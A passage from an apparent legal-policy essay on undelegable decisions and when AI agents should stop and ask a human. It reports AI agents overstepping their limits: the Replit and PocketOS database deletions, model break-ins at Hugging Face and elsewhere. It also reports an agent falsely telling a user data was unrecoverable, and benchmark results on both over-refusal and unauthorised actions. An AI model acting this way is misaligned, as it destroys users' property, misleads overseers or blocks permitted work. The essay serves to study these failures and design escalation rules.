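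In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice stopped businesses from avoiding article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the decision, and the lender would not be able to. In February 2025, in a case about a refused €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision system used their data.

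The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions if people can challenge them and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive information such as health records. These rules apply unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI that health insurers use to review treatment requests must not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide what is medically necessary, after considering the patient's own records and the treating doctor's recommendation. Regulators can fine insurers that break the rule. The ban does not mention approvals, which patients have little reason to contest, so insurers can presumably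 still automate many of them.

In 2025, Texas barred insurers' reviewers from relying "wholly or partly" on an automated system to refuse coverage, though they may use one for administrative support and to detect fraud. The same year, Illinois barred therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with a patient's consent, for keeping records.

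### When help becomes the decision

These rules differ in how much help they allow and in who can permit delegation. In the table, "nobody" means that no one can permit delegation unless the legislature changes the rule.

| Decision | Main reason | What others may do | Who can permit delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing trust assets (England) | Personal trust | Advise | Whoever sets up the trust, in the deed |
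| Making a will | Gravity | Draft it and carry messages | A court, in some places, for people who lack capacity |
| Marrying | Gravity | Stand in at the ceremony, in a few places | Nobody |
| Gifts under a power of attorney | Gravity | Advise and prepare documents | The principal, in express words |
| Settling a civil case | Gravity | Negotiate and advise | The client, who can change their mind |
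| Pleading guilty to a serious crime (US) | Gravity | Negotiate and advise | Nobody |
| Voting in public elections | Legitimacy | Help a disabled voter | The voter in Britain, nobody in the US |
| Approving a merger (Delaware) | Legitimacy | Negotiate, draft and advise | Nobody |
| Giving judgment | Legitimacy | Research and draft | The legislature, sometimes with the parties' consent |
| Using a minister's powers (UK) | Someone to answer | Usually decide in the minister's name | Parliament, which can also authorise computers |
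| Significant decisions about people (GDPR) | Claim to be heard | Prepare information for a human who really decides | The person affected, by consent or contract, or legislation |
| Refusing medical care (California) | Claim to be heard | Sort requests and make recommendations | Nobody |

Since all of these rules let others help prepare a decision, many disputes are about whether the right person made it or only signed it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal. The housing minister had signed it and could take his colleague's advice, but by committing himself always to follow that advice, he had let his colleague make the decision.

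A reviewer who has made no such promise can still approve everything automatically. Arizona has tried to prevent this in health insurance. Since July 2026, a medical director there must individually review each refusal based on medical necessity, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation "from any other source", which covers colleagues as well as software. A director who always agrees with the software may still be complying, because the software may always be right. To distinguish independent review from automatic approval, a regulator would need to know which records the director opened and whether there was time to read them.

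## Whether AI agents stop and ask: incidents and tests

A rule that an AI agent must ask a human before certain acts is useful only if agents follow it. Courts will want to know how agents usually behave, because a deployer's negligence depends partly on what the deployer should have expected. The evidence comes from a few well-documented incidents, some records of ordinary use and a growing number of tests, many of them on agents that write code.

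### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the application's live database anyway. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records. If the agent had shown Lemkin the change first, he could have refused it.

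The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying that "the rollback did work". Lemkin seems to have lost mostly time, but a user who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on recovering the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

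The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 did more damage. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the company's live database. The deletion also destroyed the backups, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent's task concerned only the staging environment, a separate copy of the company's system for trying out changes. When its login credentials failed, it could have stopped and asked for help, as a report in the AI Incident Database points out. Instead, it acted "entirely on its own initiative", as Crane put it, and broke safety rules, including one against guessing.

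The crisis lasted 30 hours. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes car rental businesses reconstructing months of bookings by hand. Railway, the cloud provider, later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database. The loss therefore fell first on PocketOS and its customers, and those customers presumably had no say in which coding agent PocketOS used.

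Crane blames Cursor, Railway and an industry that he thinks markets safety faster than it delivers it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an AI agent access to the live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to instructions that did not confine the agent to the staging environment. A rule against guessing gives an agent a reason to ask, even if it does not specify which volumes are off limits.

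OpenAI called its models' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

Incidents like these show that AI agents overstep, but not how often, because nobody reports the times when an agent stopped and asked. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions, taken in real use by agents running on Anthropic's models, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, the model asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice of approaches.

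Anthropic used its own model to classify these actions and stops, and warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A court would most like to know how often the agent should have asked but didn't. Estimating that requires tests in which researchers decide beforehand what the agent should do.

### Guessing instead of asking

Ji and colleagues built 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much harm a mistake could do. They gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of model and coding tool, with the usual requests for human approval switched off.

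The share of runs in which the agent asked a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. How the instruction described the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, the agent did what the user wanted and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several objects matched, that figure fell to 9%, and the agent changed the wrong thing in 75% of those runs.

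Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would have affected shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). Agency law expects human agents to hesitate more before acts with serious consequences. Ji and colleagues suggest that the software has an obvious question to ask when a target is missing, such as which branch to delete, but not when an action is merely dangerous.

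The coding tool also affected how often the same model asked. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own tool but 10.5% in OpenCode. A deployer that chooses the tool can therefore somewhat influence whether the agent asks. These figures come mostly from small models working without human approval, so they are weak evidence of how often larger models make such mistakes under supervision.

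Larger models also struggle to identify missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed, obscured or contradicted. The models could ask a simulated human about these facts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had complete information, but 39% when it had to find the gaps and ask about them. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex identified only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks.

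The test is harsh, because an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap, but other tests have had similar results. *AgentAbstain*, a 2026 work on when agents should hold back, reviews earlier tests in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. It describes one test of ten models in which the tendency to ask too little got worse as conversations grew longer.

### Doing more than the user asked

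Qu and colleagues studied harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords still in use. Three of the four coding products they tried deleted the passwords. An agent that did this would have completed the task but exceeded its actual authority under agency law.

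Across 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in products that let them proceed freely, depending on the product and model. In OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing, they overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. These results support examining how a deployer or developer set up the software, as well as which model it used.

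In matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, but overstepped 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement. Users rarely write such statements, so the higher figure may be closer to ordinary use. But the researchers kept only scenarios that could distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. Such scenarios are less common in everyday work, so the rate there may be lower than 17.1%.

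The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), which reports unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, because its method searches for scenarios likely to produce them. Another test, AuthorizationBench, uses 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) reports that agents in that test acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first.

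### Judging a decision and acting on it

Pochampally's own test compares models' stated choices with their actual behavior. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. For example, if a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, the agent can reasonably move one to the trash but may need permission to delete it permanently. Ten models had to choose between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing.

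Three computer science students supplied the reference answers. Individual models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted. The students were unanimous on only about half of the scenarios, so reasonable people could disagree about many of these "errors". The models were stricter than the students about actions nobody had requested.

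Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 4.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the test does not establish the cause of the drop. Still, it suggests that a developer cannot prove its agent is careful by showing that the underlying model gives careful answers.

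Models did much better when written rules settled what to do. Three models made the right choice at least 97% of the time, and their few mistakes were all unnecessary questions. This fits the result for Claude Code, but not what happened at Replit or PocketOS, where agents broke explicit instructions. The difference is possibly because the tests use short tasks, whereas an agent in the middle of a long job may run into an obstacle its instructions don't cover.

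### Asking too often

An AI agent that asked the coffee wholesaler to approve every order would never exceed its limit, but it would save the staff little work. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 combinations of models and settings, with models from five developers, on 106 workplace decisions. The models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones.

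In one scenario, every model blocked an agent from sending 12,400 debt notices based on a calculation that a legal review had found unlawful. In the matching scenario, 24 of the 30 model settings also blocked an agent from sending a single notice for A$2,840 that had passed all the required legal checks. The models seem to have reacted more to the resemblance between the scenarios than to the evidence. However, the people who labelled the scenarios also disagreed about some of them. When Serdar and Mertayak used the majority view of three other raters instead of their own labels, the rate of wrongly blocked actions rose to 41.1%.

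These results are compatible with those of Ji and colleagues because the tasks differ. SteerBench-Work gives the model enough evidence to decide, often alongside something that looks dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues' tasks leave out information the agent needs. The same model could therefore ask too often about routine payments with alarming descriptions and too rarely about deletions with vague ones. The models Serdar and Mertayak tested only read about the decisions rather than acting on them. Since Pochampally found that models ask less when they act, the 1.0% figure is probably a poor guide to how often working agents do something unsafe.

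Telling a model to ask more questions does not work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. A model trained to choose its questions matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Trinh and colleagues also used training to improve a smaller model's questions and results, so developers can reduce both errors.

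### Newer models and what deployers can foresee

Newer models are not consistently better at knowing when to ask. In Serdar and Mertayak's test, GPT-5.4-mini made the right decision 92% of the time, compared with 81% to 84% for the newer and larger GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. But in June 2026 it warned that its more capable Mythos 5 still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that Mythos 5 recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them, so better recognition alone may not prevent them. None of these tests covers the newest models available at the end of 2026.

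A business that gives a coding agent access to live data should now foresee that the agent may delete some of it, even against written instructions. This was easier to dispute before the Replit incident, but two widely reported deletions and a developer's own warning now make it hard to dispute. A rate from an artificial task cannot prove that a particular act was likely, but it can help show that a reasonable business would have taken precautions. A deployer could reply that models nearly always followed clear rules in Pochampally's test. That is a respectable defence for a small purchase, but a weaker one for an irreversible act, where a single failure can cause heavy losses and a technical block may cost little. A break-in at another company would be harder for an ordinary business to foresee than for a developer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)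 quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. Anthropic has said that its earlier publications described milder forms of the same recklessness.

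## Turning undelegable decisions into escalation requirements

The reasons for barring delegates from making wills, approving mergers or entering guilty pleas also help to identify which decisions an AI agent should escalate, meaning that it stops and asks a human to decide before it acts. The rules themselves don't apply to routine purchases such as coffee.

### From reasons to rules

Directors must approve a merger because the shareholders elected them. Nobody elected an AI agent, however capable it is, so it may draft the merger agreement and the resolution, but only the directors can adopt them. The same applies to judges' rulings. The law requires directors and judges to act themselves, so their permission for an agent to go ahead is not enough.

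People have a claim to be heard mainly about decisions that go against them. California's law on health insurance, for example, covers refusals of treatment but not approvals. By the same reasoning, an agent could grant a customer's refund request. But if the law entitles someone to a human decision, as it does for the rejection of some job applications, the agent should only prepare the decision for a human to make.

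Seriousness is harder to turn into a rule, because the law lets people delegate many serious decisions. The most important factor seems to be whether the principal can judge the act in advance. A client can tell a lawyer to accept any settlement above $50,000, because the client already knows what makes an offer acceptable. Nobody can sensibly give advance approval to delete whatever files turn out to be in the way. If the principal can state acceptable terms beforehand, an express grant of authority should be enough. If not, and the act is hard to undo, the agent should need approval each time. Both rules are easier to justify for software than for human staff, because software can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices and cannot pay for the damage.

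Trust in a particular person's judgement applies less neatly to AI agents. Few people choose an agent for its character, but the wholesaler may have tested its agent for months before giving it a login. Those tests are of little use if the agent passes its orders to another company's software, so the agent should need an express grant to do that. A developer can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, and nothing closely similar happens with human staff. After such a change, a cautious wholesaler would suspend its more generous grants until it had repeated its tests.

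Finally, a person must answer for a decision because software cannot, but a person does not have to approve everything. UK benefits legislation lets a computer decide claims as long as an official is responsible for its operation. The official needs to be able to find out what the computer did and correct it. For everyday acts, an agent should only need to report to a named person afterward.

### The coffee wholesaler's agent

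Applied to the wholesaler, these rules might produce the following list. The amounts are illustrative, apart from the existing $10,000 limit.

| What the agent may do | Acts |
|---|---|
| Prepare only | A board resolution to merge with a rival; sworn evidence in a lawsuit; rejecting a job applicant who has a legal right to a human decision |
| Act if it has an express grant | Settling customers' complaints for up to $500 each; signing supply contracts of up to six months and $10,000 in total; accepting optional terms, such as arbitration; passing work to another AI agent |
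| Act after approval each time | Orders above $10,000, counting linked orders as one; the first payment to any new bank account; permanently deleting business records; changing anything that affects the rest of the shared warehouse |
| Act and report | Orders of up to $10,000 from approved suppliers, to a total of $25,000 a week; adjusting the cooling in the wholesaler's own unit; turning down offers above its limits |

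The size of a transaction is only a rough guide to whether it needs approval. A $300 payment to a new bank account needs it, because fraudsters often ask businesses to change payment details and money sent to them is hard to recover. The wholesaler can probably sell $9,000 of coffee ordered from a familiar supplier, so that order does not need approval. The manager's approval is not enough to turn off the cooling at the warehouse, because the wholesaler has no right to cut off its neighbours' cooling without the landlord's agreement.

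When the supplier offers the bulk discount, the agent should draft the $40,000 order and send it to a manager with the price, the quantity, the storage needed and the time the offer expires. If nobody replies, it should not place the order. If the manager approves and the supplier then raises the price, the agent should ask again, because the manager approved a different deal.

An agent that asked a human every time it was unsure which rule applied would ask constantly. It could instead act and report when the act is easy to reverse, and ask first when it is not. Tests suggest that agents judge this badly, and some agents have broken explicit rules, so the wholesaler should have its bank and its storage provider block the most dangerous acts until a human approves.

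### What existing rules require

The most important binding rule is article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "monitor, intervene, and override", as ConductAtlas summarises it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about consumer credit, but not buying coffee. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

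Article 14 mostly requires that humans be able to step in, without saying when an AI system must stop and wait for them. The main exception is an escalation requirement for systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing and border control.

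Singapore's framework is more specific about when to ask, but it is voluntary. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations that use AI agents, and the law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide. FutureCIO reports that, under the framework, organisations should define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". The framework suggests checkpoints for irreversible acts, including payments and permanent deletion. Requiring approval for every purchase would go much further than the wholesaler's list, but each organisation chooses its own checkpoints.

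On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models, which runs to 37 pages according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that a model must fail at its task if it could succeed only by meaningfully violating the code. Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it without renewed authorisation. Web pages, files and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default, so a supplier's email saying that a manager had approved the order would not count as approval.

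The draft binds nobody outside Microsoft and does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft was not yet using it to train models, though a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence, not as a control, which seems right. A wholesaler could test whether its agent stops at the agreed point, and a documented promise that it would stop might help in a dispute with Microsoft. But by its own terms, the code does not change anyone's duties under contracts or the law.

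In the US, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, would impose binding duties on AI agents that consumers use on large online platforms. An agent could not manage a user's purchases or accounts in ways inconsistent with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission. Companies could not use their terms of service to avoid these duties.

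A prudent person would sometimes ask first, so the bill might require escalation indirectly. It expressly requires permission only for passing on authority. However, it would let the FTC set the scope of agents' access in particular commercial settings, and the FTC could perhaps use that power to list purchases that need approval. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill, which is pending in a Senate committee, does not address when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss from an unauthorised act. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a much more expensive one than expected, who pays would depend on other law.

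Most of the binding, specific rules, such as the state laws on refusing medical care, apply to a single profession or industry. Those state laws protect patients well, but a legislature that continued this way would need a separate statute for each industry.

### Reviewers who approve without looking

An approval requirement does little good if the human always clicks "yes". People tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When a usually reliable aid failed to flag a problem, students who had the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

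Expertise makes reviewers less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but many experts still do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to less than half. These specialists could examine the mammograms themselves, whereas a manager who approves a coffee order may see only the agent's description of it.

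Reviewers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer faces similar odds if 99 of an agent's 100 requests are fine. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct a hasty answer, which suggests holding an approved order for a minute so that the manager can withdraw it.

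Singapore's regulator warns that users may over-trust systems that have worked well in the past, according to Fintech News Singapore, and Mondaq reports that its remedies include regular audits and real-time monitoring. Airports check their security staff more directly, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. A deployer could similarly add a few bad requests to the queue and see whether the reviewer catches them. Ben Green (2022), who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that agencies should have evidence that people can provide this oversight before relying on it. The same condition would be sensible for any legal requirement of human approval.

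The reviewer may also become the person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault, since police believed she had been watching a television programme on her phone, but Uber had given her a long, monotonous job that people are known to do badly.

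Removing all responsibility from reviewers would probably make them less careful. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer such errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. A reasonable compromise would be to hold reviewers responsible to their employer for skipping a check they had time to do, but not for relying on an agent's misleading summary or for missing one bad request among 900.

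An approval requirement can help outsiders obtain compensation even when it fails to prevent the harm. If a manager carelessly approves a request to turn off the cooling in the whole warehouse, the cheese importer could hold the wholesaler vicariously liable because a human employee was at fault. The importer could not do so for the software's own act.

### Too many questions, or too little time

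Supporters of AI agents object that constant questions would destroy most of the benefit. People may also start to dismiss the questions, as doctors often do with drug safety alerts in hospital software. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many overrides were justified, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one. Similarly, Anthropic's study of real use found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

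An agent should ask when asking prevents more expected loss than it costs. Suppose that 5% of unusually large coffee orders are unwanted, that getting rid of the beans costs $12,000, and that a manager catches three in four of the unwanted orders. Asking then saves an average of $450 per order (0.05 × 0.75 × $12,000), while five minutes of the manager's time might cost $5. Delay may occasionally lose a discount too, but the discount would have to be large to change the answer. For a $200 stationery order with the same odds and a possible loss of $60, asking saves an average of $2.25, which is less than the $5 it costs.

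A business that bears the loss from an agent's actions can decide for itself whether requiring human approval is worthwhile. It has less reason to consider losses to outsiders unless the law makes it pay for them. This suggests that legislators should require approval mainly for acts that endanger outsiders, and let deployers set their own spending limits.

When decisions happen too fast for anyone to approve them, a person has to set limits in advance and software has to enforce them. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to US stock markets, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A regulation already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million.

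Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and the staff did not act on them. An agent that works faster than humans can respond should therefore stop when it reaches its limit, not just send a message and carry on.

Another objection is that the old lists of undelegable decisions reflect history as much as reason. In *Taylor v. Griswold* (1834), a New Jersey court held that shareholders had to vote in person unless the company's charter allowed proxies. Hardly anyone would defend that rule for a large company today. Trustees can also delegate more than they once could, and the rule against guardians seeking a divorce for their wards looks doubtful.

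This is a good argument against copying the lists into an AI agent's instructions, but a weaker one against using the reasons behind them. If a reason no longer holds, the requirement should be dropped. For instance, better software may remove the need to approve certain deletions if reliable backups make them easy to reverse, but it would not make a merger valid without the directors' approval. A deployer must still obey an outdated legal rule until a court or legislature changes it, because the agent's act would be invalid if it ignored the rule.

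### If the agent does not ask

Lawmakers could respond to a missed escalation by invalidating the act, making the deployer pay for the harm, presuming that the deployer was negligent, or imposing a fine. These responses would affect innocent third parties very differently.

Treating the order as invalid would be harsh on a coffee supplier that could not have known it needed approval. It would also let the wholesaler wait to see whether coffee prices fell before mentioning the missing approval. UK company law addresses a similar problem in section 40 of the Companies Act 2006, which lets someone who deals with a company in good faith ignore limits in its constitution on the directors' power to bind it. Even knowing about a limit is not by itself bad faith. A rule for AI agents should probably be less generous and protect only suppliers that neither knew nor should have known that a required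 approval was missing.

Acts that an agent may only prepare should stay invalid even if the other party was innocent, but the deployer should compensate anyone who reasonably relied on them. If the other company's innocence could make a merger valid, a board could avoid its duty by letting software approve the deal and keeping quiet about it. Section 204 of Delaware's corporation law softens the consequences for companies by letting a board approve many defective acts afterwards.

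Making the deployer liable is best for the victim of an accident. If the wholesaler's agent needed approval to touch the building's controls and did not ask, the cheese importer would recover its $25,000 without proving that anyone was careless, even if the wholesaler had tested the agent thoroughly. That seems acceptable for dangerous acts, because the wholesaler can buy insurance and block the agent's access. Liability for every breach of an internal rule would be excessive and might persuade deployers to write fewer rules.

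A presumption of negligence would leave careful deployers a defence. California's Evidence Code presumes that a person failed to take due care if they broke a statute and harmed someone the statute was meant to protect, in the way it was meant to prevent. The person can rebut the presumption by showing that they did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. If a statute required approval before an agent changed shared safety controls, the importer could rely on this presumption. The presumption would usually not help the coffee supplier, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses.

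The deployer could also argue that asking would have made no difference. If the manager approved every request, the agent would have turned off the cooling anyway, so the failure to ask did not cause the loss. Accepting this argument would reward deployers whose reviews were worthless. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon had not warned a patient of a small risk, which then materialised. She would not have had the operation that day if warned, but she could not say that she would never have had it. The House of Lords held the surgeon liable by three votes to two, largely because the duty to warn would otherwise have meant little. A court could reason similarly about a duty to ask, but it would be simpler for a statute to rule out the argument. The European Commission proposed a presumption of causation for some AI claims in 2022, but later withdrew it.

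A fine punishes the deployer or developer without compensating anyone. It is most useful when an agent causes many small losses that nobody would sue over, such as an unwanted $3 charge to each of a million users. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would count each affected user as a separate violation. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for breaching the oversight duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For sellers, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes only a plan for the FTC to develop proposals to protect businesses from agents' fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake".

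A missed report should normally have no effect on outsiders. If the agent buys $9,000 of coffee within its limits but does not report the purchase, the supplier still has an enforceable contract. The wholesaler may have a claim against the developer if the beans go stale before its staff learn they have arrived.
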